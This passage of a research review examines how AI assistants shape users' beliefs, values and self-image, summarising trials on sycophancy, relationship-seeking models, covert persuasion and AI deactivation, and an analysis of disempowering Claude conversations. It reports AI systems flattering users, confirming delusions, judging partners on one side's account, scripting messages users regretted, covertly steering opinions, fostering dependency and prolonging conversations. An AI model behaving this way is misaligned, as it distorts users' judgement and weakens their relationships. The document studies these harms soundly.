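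Self-efficacy was the only outcome about how people saw themselves, and neither kind of personalisation affected it. This is reasonably good evidence that five days with a chatbot that knows its users doesn't make them feel much more or less capable than five days with one that doesn't. The researchers report only the comparison between groups, so we can't tell whether the conversations themselves affected self-efficacy. The measure was also very general, so it might miss a change if Lena became more confident about refusing her colleague's work but felt no better equipped for life as a whole.

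### Where people take their problems

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day trial that MIT researchers ran with OpenAI. Fang and colleagues published the trial's main results in 2025 as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. Both papers describe the same 981 people, so they count as one experiment.

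Participants used ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for a month. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. At the start and end of the month, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could choose both a chatbot and a person.

| Assigned topic | Chose AI at the start | Chose AI at the end | Chose a person at the start | Chose a person at the end |
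|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

After adjusting for initial preferences, the researchers found that the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and 2.25 times as high in the open-ended group. The open-ended result is perhaps more relevant to everyday use, since nobody told that group to confide in ChatGPT. Only about 10% of their conversations involved emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group.

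The shift away from people was smaller and less consistent. It was significantly larger in the personal group than in the non-personal group, but the open-ended and non-personal groups didn't differ significantly. After a month of personal conversations, 72% still said they would talk to a person. Many seem to have added AI to their options without ruling out talking to people.

Before the month began, however, 31.6% of the personal group chose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. With roughly 330 people in each group, random assignment would rarely produce a gap that large. A likely reason is that different kinds of people dropped out of each group or failed to follow the instructions. Of the 1,911 people who completed the first survey, only 981 remained in the analysis. Adjusting for initial preferences helps, but it can't remove every difference between the people who remained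 in each group.

Shi and colleagues also analyzed the conversations. People were more likely to prefer AI at the end if they had often shared problems with ChatGPT, or if it had often validated their feelings or expressed empathy. These patterns don't establish what caused the change, because someone who already finds ChatGPT a good listener will probably tell it more and receive more sympathy.

These findings cover what people said they would do, and nobody tracked whom they actually talked to. If the preference did affect behaviour, close partners could lose some of their influence. Daniel can help Lena become more assertive partly because she tells him about her day. If she began taking her worries to an assistant instead, he would have fewer chances to help, and the assistant would have more influence over how she saw those worries.

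### Liking an AI less but wanting more of it

The AI's personality could also matter. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a model tried to form a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking model joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed interest in the person, while a relationship-avoiding one was formal and cool.

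The researchers controlled this with a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is a list that shifts those numbers in a chosen direction, in this case toward relationship-seeking:

new internal state = original internal state + λ × steering vector

The number λ sets the strength and direction of the shift, and at 0 the model behaves as usual. The researchers made five versions, with λ ranging from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). They preferred this method to written instructions because users can't easily override it in conversation.

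In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional and personal matters or British policy debates, and varied whether the model could use earlier conversations.

In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings fell slightly for the relationship-seeking models and rose for the relationship-avoiding ones. People rated the two kinds as equally helpful throughout.

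Yet people with relationship-seeking models became more attached. Averaged over the month, they were 6 points sadder when their conversations ended. At the end, they also expressed a 5.8-point stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, after adjustment for their initial intentions. Discussing emotional matters instead of policy raised that intention by 7.5 points.

This is the clearest case in the five experiments of an AI changing what people wanted for their own future, in this case by making them want more AI. Such a change would benefit a company that sells companionship, but it would be less welcome for users whose ideals have nothing to do with AI, because time with a companion would leave them less time to pursue those ideals. However, the researchers measured intentions, not what people did after the trial.

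Kirk and colleagues describe the pattern as a gap between liking and wanting, which researchers also use to explain addiction. They classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that over the month these participants became sadder about parting from the model while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would show these signs.

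"Dependency" may be too strong a word for this. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sorry that something is ending without depending on it. Nearly twice as many participants, 45%, became both fonder of the model and sadder about parting from it, which looks more like ordinary attachment.

After four weeks, people who used relationship-seeking AI did not differ measurably from those who used relationship-avoiding AI on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being, or on one of loneliness and social connection. People who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy.

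That small gap may not mean that emotional conversations did harm. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and returned a month later. People who discussed policy for a month had better emotional health than this group, while people who discussed emotional matters for a month had about the same emotional health as this group. The researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two trials, so this comparison is only suggestive.

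The largest effects were on how people thought about AI. Users of relationship-seeking models moved about 14 points toward seeing the AI as a friend instead of a tool, though on average people still saw it as more of a tool. They were also 11 points more inclined to say that AI seems conscious and 5 points more inclined to say that it really is conscious. Memory had little effect on most outcomes, as in the DeepMind study.

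### Two weeks without AI

Giving people an AI for a month is a poor way to study those who have used one for years. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid 625 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT to go without AI assistants, randomly assigning them to either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses for AI services, and the researchers also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

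About 84% of these people said they used AI most often for productivity, and a fifth had never used it for social purposes. If giving it up affected their social lives, losing AI companionship probably wasn't the reason.

People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than those who gave it up for a day, by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move someone of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. They also reported more social support and more in-person contact. They didn't spend significantly more time socialising over the whole period, but the gap between the groups grew as the days went by. They spent no more or less time working.

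In written comments, 42% of those who gave up AI for two weeks described better social interactions, and about the same share noticed little or no change. Nearly 8% mentioned asking other people for something they would otherwise have asked an AI for, such as a recipe or help with ideas for work. Zhao and colleagues suggest that assistants may reduce social contact by making these small requests unnecessary. If Lena asked a colleague how to word a refusal, she might discover that the colleague has the same problem.

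An earlier experiment seems to show the opposite. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people talked to a companion chatbot each day for a week and reported feeling less lonely after the conversations than before them. But someone can feel less lonely after a chat and still become lonelier over the long run if chatting replaces some of their contact with people. The two studies also used different kinds of AI, and their control groups did different things, so neither refutes the other.

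Giving up AI for two weeks had no significant effect on people's mood or broader psychological well-being. Two weeks after the trial, however, those who had given up AI reported stronger feelings of competence and autonomy than the control group, each by 0.18 standard deviations. They were also still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

This is the closest the five experiments come to evidence that everyday use of an assistant affects the self-concept. People may well feel more capable after writing their own emails for two weeks, but the differences in competence and autonomy weren't significant when the two weeks ended, and it isn't obvious why they would appear only after people could use AI again. The autonomy result was also borderline after correction for testing several outcomes.

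Pride is another possible explanation. People in the two-week group had completed a difficult challenge and could earn an $80 bonus for it, while the control group had only given up AI for a day. Finishing two weeks without sugar might also make people feel competent and in control. A comparison group that gave up something else for two weeks would help test this explanation.

The trial has other weaknesses. Participants knew they were giving up AI, so those who expected to socialise more may have deliberately done so. About 86% of the two-week group completed the main trial's final survey, compared with 74% of the control group. Only 442 of the original 625 people answered the later follow-up. The researchers also recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably left out those who rely on it most.

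### Slow hints and open arguments

An assistant could steer Lena toward tact without openly arguing for it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a political version of this. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

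Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. A single open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

This is reassuring for anyone who fears that hidden influence will inevitably build up over time. It also complicates Susser and colleagues' view that people can guard against an influence once they know about it. Being open about the influence didn't protect people here, though an open argument at least gives them reasons they can examine and reject.

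The result may not apply to Lena's view of herself. The covert chatbot had to wait for users to mention economic policy, which many people probably don't do for weeks at a time, but Lena mentions her own behaviour most evenings. She also hears other opinions about the economy from the news and from friends, while perhaps nobody except her assistant tells her that she is a people-pleaser. The chatbot had to argue against a view people already held, whereas an assistant that flatters Lena or confirms her doubts would meet less resistance. A trial in which researchers secretly tried to change how participants see themselves would raise serious ethical problems.

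### How much use it takes, and how long the changes last

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment and the wish for AI companionship peaked with a moderately relationship-seeking model (λ = 0.5) and were lower with the warmest one. The researchers suggest that people find an AI off-putting when it displays too much emotion or claims a life it hasn't had. They estimated that the typical leading model released in 2025 behaved like their model at about λ = 0.28. That is below the peak, so making such a model somewhat warmer could increase attachment.

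Repeated contact seems to matter for some outcomes. One conversation with a relationship-seeking model had no detectable effect on whether people believed that AI is conscious or on their intention to seek AI companionship a month later. Four weeks of conversations did affect that intention. However, the covert persuasion trial shows that even eight weeks of use can have almost no effect if the influence is weak or rarely comes up.

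How long people have been using AI may matter more than how many hours a day they use it. When Zhao and colleagues took AI away, loneliness fell more for people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but it fell no more for people who used AI for more hours a day. Perhaps AI becomes part of a person's routines over the years, so removing it changes more of their day. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign years of use, and early adopters of ChatGPT may differ from newer users in other ways.

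Much less is known about how long any change lasts once people stop. The trials of personalised advice, ChatGPT conversations and relationship-seeking AI all took their final measurements as the daily conversations were ending, so their results could include changes that would have faded within a week. The trial of giving up AI did measure people later, but its lasting effects on loneliness, competence and autonomy come from those who chose to return. People who had gone without AI for two weeks also said they were still using it less than the control group, which could have prolonged the effects, although records from the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT data didn't show a significant difference in use.

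The best evidence that a conversation can have lasting effects again concerns politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If the effect of the open conversation in Velez and colleagues' trial faded at that rate, 8 or 9 of the 21 points would be left after a month, still far more than the covert chatbot achieved in eight weeks. Opinions about a policy may last because people remember the arguments for them. A self-description might fade faster if Lena goes back to work and finds herself agreeing to everything again, or last longer if she starts to act on it.

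## How often do real conversations displace users' own judgement, and what can developers change?

The trials of long-term use measured the effects of giving people an assistant or taking it away. They can't show how often an ordinary conversation leads someone to hand over their own judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases of this in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025.

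### What the study counted

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. A conversation is disempowering if it moves someone in any of these directions.

Suppose Lena is deciding whether to leave her firm. An assistant might convince her, wrongly, that nobody else would hire her. It might lead her to put salary and job titles ahead of the independence she cares about more. Or it might write an angry resignation letter that doesn't express what she thinks, and she might send it anyway.

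Losing a skill doesn't count by itself. In the researchers' example, someone who relies on GPS may forget how to navigate by the stars and still be just as able to live by their values. Similarly, Lena could safely forget how to format a spreadsheet, but losing the ability to refuse a request in person would matter because she needs it to act on what she values.

Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a user values or what they did after closing the app. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that make disempowerment more likely. They compare this to a visit to the doctor, who controls the patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. That control creates the potential for harm even if the doctor behaves perfectly.

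This measure can overstate or understate risk. If Lena asks every week for the exact wording of a difficult message, her conversations could count as risky even if the wording says just what she means. But an assistant that gently favoured tact on forty evenings might never get a high risk rating, because the researchers judged each conversation separately.

One Claude model first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as technical work. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each form of potential. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. With only four levels, that is a lenient test, so the results are better read as rough rates than exact counts.

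### Rates by severity and topic

The table gives approximate rates from the summary that Anthropic published alongside the paper.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In a mild case involving value judgements, the user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on a moral question but still decides for themselves. In a moderate case, the user regularly treats Claude as the judge of right and wrong, for instance by asking whether they are a good person. In a severe case, the user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude and may say that they trust only Claude's guidance.

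Severe cases are rare, but there can still be many of them because so many people use assistants. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs, if its rate matched Claude's. Other assistants have different users and behave differently, so their rates could be quite different.

The overall rates also understate the risk in personal conversations, because about 40% of the conversations involved software development, where moderate or severe potential was well under 1%. The rate for conversations about relationships and lifestyle was about 8% in the paper, or 9.5% in Anthropic's summary. Health and wellness, and society and culture, came next at around 5% or 6% each. So when Lena asks about her marriage or her colleagues, the relevant rate is closer to one in twelve than one in a thousand,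 though most of those cases would be moderate.

Potential was also higher when users seemed vulnerable, were attached to Claude, depended on it or treated it as an authority. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

### What happened in these conversations

When Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with what they already thought, and rarely by making things up. These beliefs were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling, but beliefs about the user's own identity and abilities were also common. In some severe cases, Claude agreed with users who believed they were prophets or victims of organised surveillance, and the users built further claims on each confirmation.

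In conversations about value judgements, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave, after hearing only one side. In conversations about actions, it wrote complete messages for users to send to people they were dating, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and scripts, and seldom objected to them. Anthropic concludes that people were voluntarily giving up their judgement and that Claude went along with it.

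The researchers also found signs of actual harm. They found evidence that users had adopted and acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. The second group included about 50 cases in which people sent messages that Claude had written or coached to partners, relatives or former partners. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition."

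People who had adopted false beliefs mostly went on believing them. Some had ended relationships or lost money as a result.

The study found no confirmed case of a value judgement that conflicted with the user's own values. That isn't very reassuring, because the method could detect such a case only if the user noticed the conflict and mentioned it in the same conversation. If an assistant had weakened Lena's wish to be assertive, she would have no reason to complain. The researchers think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound.

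### Why the rate rose during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in a sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. However, it took place over several months, and a change caused by the models alone should have appeared almost immediately. People were also discussing riskier topics, but the rate rose within those topics too.

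Users might instead have become more comfortable confiding in Claude, or more vulnerable people might have started leaving feedback. Better models could also have produced some of the increase by making fewer basic mistakes, since fewer complaints about broken code would leave personal conversations as a larger share of the feedback. The researchers can't separate these explanations, and the data end a year ago, before several newer generations of models.

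Anthropic reports that sycophancy has been falling with each generation of its models. If so, sycophancy alone can't easily explain the rise. The company also says that reducing sycophancy would not be enough to solve the problem.

### How training on approval could reward these replies

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, whichever of the three forms it took. When there were signs of actual harm, approval stayed above average if users had adopted false beliefs, but fell well below average if they had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, probably because many of these users had expressed regret.

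Training could turn this early approval into a habit. Suppose Lena cancels a visit to her mother at the last minute and asks an assistant whether she was wrong. One reply tells her she was right to put herself first, while another asks how much notice she gave.

Let's say 60% of the people who compare the two replies prefer the first. A preference model's scores are commonly tied to such choices by this formula:

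probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(score of A − score of B)</sup>)

If 60% of people prefer one reply to another, its score is about 0.4 higher. An assistant trained hard enough to score well would therefore give that reply nearly every time, although 40% of people preferred the other one. Developers usually limit how far this training can move an assistant from its earlier behaviour, which weakens the effect.

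Later events don't change the score. People compared the replies before Lena's mother stopped calling, and most of them have never met Lena or her mother.

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Google researchers call this problem "alignment myopia", by which they mean that developers pay too much attention to what users like now and too little to the longer-term consequences. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI first made them more productive and then gradually eroded their expertise. A rating from the first month would not have shown the loss. The researchers don't claim that current training methods are the only cause of such harms.

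Sharma and colleagues tested part of this explanation by writing 360 artificial conversations that encouraged an assistant to take over the user's judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then chose the best reply from increasingly large sets. If the model had favoured disempowering replies, it should have chosen them more often as the sets grew.

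The share of these replies barely changed. The preference model didn't strongly encourage them, but it didn't discourage them either, and it sometimes chose one when a better alternative was available. The test used artificial conversations and a noisy automatic grader, so it could have missed a small effect. It is also weak evidence about an assistant trained directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which would push it harder toward such replies. Together with the finding by Yang and colleagues that small models were already sycophantic before preference alignment, the result suggests that training on approval often fails to remove the problem. It also weakens the case that such training is the main cause.

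### What sycophantic advice does to people

Ratings and transcripts can't show what would have happened if the assistant had answered differently. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans.

The researchers first measured how readily 11 models, including GPT-4o and others now well behind the leading ones, endorsed what users had done. They gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases.

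In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. Half had a sycophantic chatbot that endorsed their actions, and half had one that disapproved. On a seven-point scale, those with the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had been in the right (by 1.03 points) and were less willing to apologise or repair the relationship (by 0.49 points). They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

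The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dilemma taken from the forum and read a single reply. Neither a warm, humanlike tone nor telling people that the reply came from a human changed these effects. Sycophantic replies were less likely to discuss the other person's point of view, which may partly explain why they reduced people's wish to apologise.

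These results show that people's judgements depend on which reply they get, but they can't show how much sycophancy alone distorts judgement. The comparison chatbot disapproved of users, so some of the difference must come from its criticism. Nobody established who was at fault in the 800 real conflicts, so some users who felt they were in the right may have been correct.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, addressed the first problem by adding a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In a single-conversation study with 1,099 people, those who used the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one. The two papers measured different outcomes, so they don't contradict each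 other, but this result suggests that criticism accounted for much of the difference Cheng and colleagues found.

In their main trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

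| Outcome on a seven-point scale | Sycophantic | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| How much more understood people felt by other people than by the chatbot | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Satisfaction with their social interactions | 5.51 | 5.70 |

People who used the sycophantic chatbot were also more inclined to take personal problems to it. The gap between their willingness to ask the chatbot and their willingness to ask friends or family was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. They did not spend less time with other people. The effects on satisfaction and advice-seeking were small, about 0.2 standard deviations each, and the researchers had planned the satisfaction measure only as exploratory.

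Three weeks of agreement had little effect on how people saw themselves. They didn't rate themselves significantly more favourably compared with the average person, and they were no less humble about their own opinions. They rated themselves slightly more favourably compared with people in their own lives (0.11 standard deviations), but this could easily be chance. For someone like Lena, the clearest risk in this trial is instead that talking to Daniel may start to seem harder and less rewarding, which would weaken one of the better influences on her.

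### When users want to defer

People may approve of conversations in which they defer to an assistant because they want to defer. Sharma and colleagues take this possibility seriously, noting that children defer to their parents and that some adults choose relationships in which another person has authority over them. They consider deference harmful only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that conflict with the person's values.

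This defence is reasonable in many cases. If Lena doesn't care about the wording of her thank-you note to her in-laws, having an assistant write it expresses her values well enough, since she would rather spend the time on something else. Someone exhausted from caring for a sick child may sensibly ask to be told what to cook.

The defence is weaker when users misunderstand what they are deferring to, because they can hardly consent to something they don't know is happening. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often described sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair" when the chatbots were only repeating the participants' own views. Lena may think she has received an independent opinion of her marriage when the chatbot has mostly repeated her own account with more confidence.

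Researchers also disagree about what a good reply would be. In the preference-model test, when someone deferred a value judgement to Claude, a direct answer could count as disempowering, while a reply that pointed them back to their own values would not. Yet Cheng and colleagues used a chatbot that disapproved of users as the better alternative to a sycophantic one. If Lena asks whether she treated her mother badly, an honest "yes, I think so" would avoid sycophancy but might count as taking over her judgement. The assistant might do better to say what it thinks, admit that it hasn't heard her mother's side, and let Lena decide.

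### What the developers' rules say

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules on these matters. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and the company uses the document in training. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company calls its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026).

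The two documents largely agree about flattery. The constitution, dated January 2026, tells Claude not to flatter users or try to maximise how much they use it. The Model Spec tells OpenAI's assistants not to change their position just to agree with the user, and to give honest criticism when asked for feedback. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on 18 August clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This could matter when someone like Lena begins a personal conversation with "everyone at work thinks I'm weak."

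The constitution's test for dependence is whether the person would approve of it on reflection. Someone who just wants working code doesn't need a programming lesson unless they have said they want to improve. Claude can give emotional support while helping the person find other sources of it. Since October 2025, the Model Spec has included guidance for assistants to support users' relationships with other people and avoid encouraging emotional reliance. The August update added detail about what is appropriate with teenagers.

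Under its constitution, Claude should respect people's right to make their own decisions and not influence them by exploiting psychological weaknesses. The constitution includes a simple test for this: whether Claude would be comfortable telling the person how it was influencing them. The test would catch most of what Susser and colleagues call manipulation, but not a habit from training that the model can't detect in itself. The Model Spec forbids the assistant from steering users toward its own agenda, including by leaving out relevant viewpoints. That comes closer to addressing the problem of an assistant that never mentions one of Lena's options.

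Assistants don't always follow these rules. In the EUDAIMONIA tests, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released after the constitution, still tried to prolong some conversations.

### Asking for aims, and letting users correct the record

An assistant that knows what Lena wants to become could support that ideal instead of a typical user's. It could infer her ideal from her conversations or ask her. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) tested how well an AI can infer people's values from conversation. Twenty people in their twenties chatted for about a month with "Day", a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4 that behaved like a friend. An AI then used the chats to predict each person's answers to a 57-question survey of their values.

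The predictions matched people's own answers exactly 30% of the time and came within one point on a six-point scale 64% of the time, but if both answers and predictions were random and evenly spread across the scale, they would be that close 44% of the time. When participants compared charts of their values without knowing which was which, 75% preferred the one based on their own survey answers.

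The AI often assumed that people didn't care about things they hadn't mentioned. It gave one participant 2 out of 6 for caring about nature, though he had given himself 6. It also sometimes confused a feeling with a value. One woman had said she was embarrassed to exist, so the AI inferred that avoiding shame was very important to her, but she rated this as only a little like her. An assistant could easily make the same mistake with Lena and infer that she values harmony because she keeps giving in.

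Worse, people sometimes accepted the mistakes. One participant had said he valued his country's security, but when he read the AI's explanation that he never thought about it, he accepted this. The AI may have been right, since people also misread survey questions and describe themselves as they would like to be. But the exchange shows how an inferred profile could change the self-concept it is meant to record.

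Asking users directly avoids some of these errors. An assistant could ask Lena what she is working toward, show her what it has stored and let her correct or delete it. Yun and colleagues recommend making such records visible, limited and revocable. They also suggest showing the evidence for each inference along with reasons to doubt it, and asking what the user thinks before giving the AI's view. Lena's own answer would then be on record before the assistant could influence it.

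The main risk is that a written aim may stay on file after the user no longer wants it. Dating each entry and asking about it every few months would help, though frequent questions would be tiresome and could encourage people to invent aims. A detailed file on someone's ideals is also valuable to advertisers and anyone else who wants to influence that person. In the study, 17 of the 20 participants worried about companies building such profiles. The file might also describe people who never agreed to be in it, such as Daniel.

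### Disagreeing honestly

An assistant that tells users when it thinks they are wrong would challenge them, as effective partners do. Developers could probably keep its style friendly without losing the benefit of the criticism, because tone made no difference to how replies affected people's judgements in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

Users may like a less sycophantic assistant less. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot, without labels, and choose which one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%. These people tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Each trial conversation lasted only three turns, so people were choosing on first impressions. Even so, letting users pick their assistant's style is unlikely to solve the problem.

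Disagreement doesn't seem to do users much emotional harm. At the end of the three-week trial, people who used the challenging chatbot had about the same emotional well-being as those who used the sycophantic one, although they had felt less good after each conversation.

The greater danger is that the assistant may be wrong, because it usually gets only one side's account of a conflict. By confidently challenging someone in an abusive relationship, it could persuade them that they share the blame. An assistant required to disagree a certain amount would be no more honest than one that always agrees. It should disagree about particular facts or actions, explain why, and ask for missing information.

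### Offering several paths

If Lena asks what to do about her colleague, an assistant could describe three or four options and the downsides of each, instead of writing one message for her to send. This makes a single suggestion less likely to seem like the natural choice and gives her a reason to consider what she values.

While designing their experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. An assistant that lists options without comment may therefore seem to endorse whatever the user was already planning. Giving the strongest objection to each option would make that misunderstanding less likely.

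A list of options can also hide the assistant's influence, because the assistant chooses which options to include and which to put first. Giving everyone the same four options could shift them all in the same direction. Some people also need a clear answer. Someone who is thinking about suicide, for example, shouldn't get a balanced list of possibilities. Sharma and colleagues say that in an acute crisis, immediate safety should come before empowerment.

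### Rewarding what users endorse later

Besides changing what an assistant does in a conversation, developers could change what training rewards. They could ask users some weeks later whether they are glad they followed the advice, and give that answer more weight than their first reaction. If Lena sent an angry message in March and regretted it in April, her regret would count against the reply that led her to send it.

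The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings suggest that asking users for a later rating would help in some cases. People approved of having their messages written for them until they had sent one and regretted it. A later rating would capture more of that regret, because many people never return to the conversation to express it.

But later approval would fail in some cases. In the same data, people who had adopted false beliefs, and even acted on them, still rated their conversations highly. Rewarding their continued approval would encourage an assistant to mislead people so thoroughly that they never found out. This is a practical version of the problem Carroll and colleagues described, in which an AI does well by changing the person who gives the final score. Developers would need to check separately whether what the assistant told people was true.

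Later ratings are also slow to arrive, few people would give them, and those who did might be unusually pleased or angry. Lena's view in April would depend partly on luck, since good advice can turn out badly. To connect her answer with a conversation from March, the company would have to keep the conversation, or at least a record of it, for longer, which increases the risk to her privacy.

Sharma and colleagues suggest a supplement that doesn't require waiting: training preference models to score empowerment directly. A developer could start with replies that assistants can already write, since the preference model in their test sometimes passed over a suitable one. Deciding what the score should favour is difficult. Their own grader sometimes rated two replies with identical advice differently because only one added a phrase such as "but you know best." An assistant trained on that score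 might learn to add the phrase without changing anything else.

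## How could good and bad influence be told apart over months or years?

To find out whether an assistant helped Lena become assertive or talked her out of wanting to, researchers would need to know what she wanted before she started confiding in it. The trials so far didn't record people's ideal selves at the start and check them again months later, and most were short. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, August 2026) describes five controlled studies of repeated chatbot use, the longest lasting 12 weeks. It lists drift in users' values and goals among the effects that researchers can observe only over long periods. It calls for studies that treat the assistant as an intervention and measure its effects on people, but it doesn't design one to detect this kind of drift.

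### Recording the starting point

At the start of such a study, each person would rate their actual self (A0) and ideal self (I0) on the same list of traits, from 0 to 100, and write down their main goals. Months later, they would rate both selves again (A1 and I1). The researchers would also need the assistant's profile on the same traits (M).

Everyone should rate some of the same traits, so that researchers can compare people. Participants should also add a few of their own, because a fixed list might leave out the quality someone cares about most. Collecting the first ratings twice, about a week apart, would show how much people's answers vary when nothing has happened, and would partly deal with the tendency to answer more consistently the second time.

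Each goal needs a definition of success that someone else could check. "Be more assertive" is hard to judge, but "turn down work that isn't mine at least twice a month" is fairly clear.

M is harder to measure. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate itself, and users' ratings closely matched its own. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that psychologists developed these scales for people, and that a model's answers only superficially resemble human behaviour. A self-rating could also miss the traits an assistant encourages, which matter most here. An accommodating assistant might still encourage its users to be blunt. Researchers could therefore ask the assistant a fixed set of personal questions and have independent readers score which traits its replies encourage. The same calculations would work with either profile, and using both would show whether people drift toward the assistant's own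 traits or the ones it recommends.

Finding people who haven't yet been influenced will be hard because so many already use an assistant. Someone who has confided in ChatGPT for two years may have changed before the study begins. A reasonable compromise would be to recruit people who use assistants for work but rarely talk to them about their own lives.

### Three measures of change

Let D be the distance between two profiles, found by adding up the absolute differences across all the traits. Suppose Lena's study covers only two traits, and she and the assistant have these profiles:

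| Profile | Assertiveness | Accommodation |
|---|---|---|
| Actual self at the start (A0) | 40 | 80 |
| Ideal self at the start (I0) | 80 | 60 |
| Actual self a year later (A1) | 45 | 85 |
| Ideal self a year later (I1) | 50 | 85 |
| Assistant (M) | 50 | 90 |

At the start, Lena is 40 points less assertive and 20 points more accommodating than she would like to be, so D(A0, I0) is 60. The researchers can then calculate three things.

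| Measure | Formula | Lena's result |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent progress | D(A0, I0) − D(A1, I1) | 60 − 5 = 55 |
| Progress toward the original ideal | D(A0, I0) − D(A1, I0) | 60 − 60 = 0 |
| Pull of the ideal toward the assistant | D(I0, M) − D(I1, M) | 60 − 5 = 55 |

The gap between who Lena is and who she wants to be has almost closed because her ideal has shifted toward who she is now. She is no closer to the woman she wanted to be in January. She has become 5 points more assertive, which brought her closer to that earlier ideal, but also 5 points more accommodating, which took her just as far away from it.

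This follows from a simple identity:

apparent progress = progress toward the original ideal + [D(A1, I0) − D(A1, I1)]

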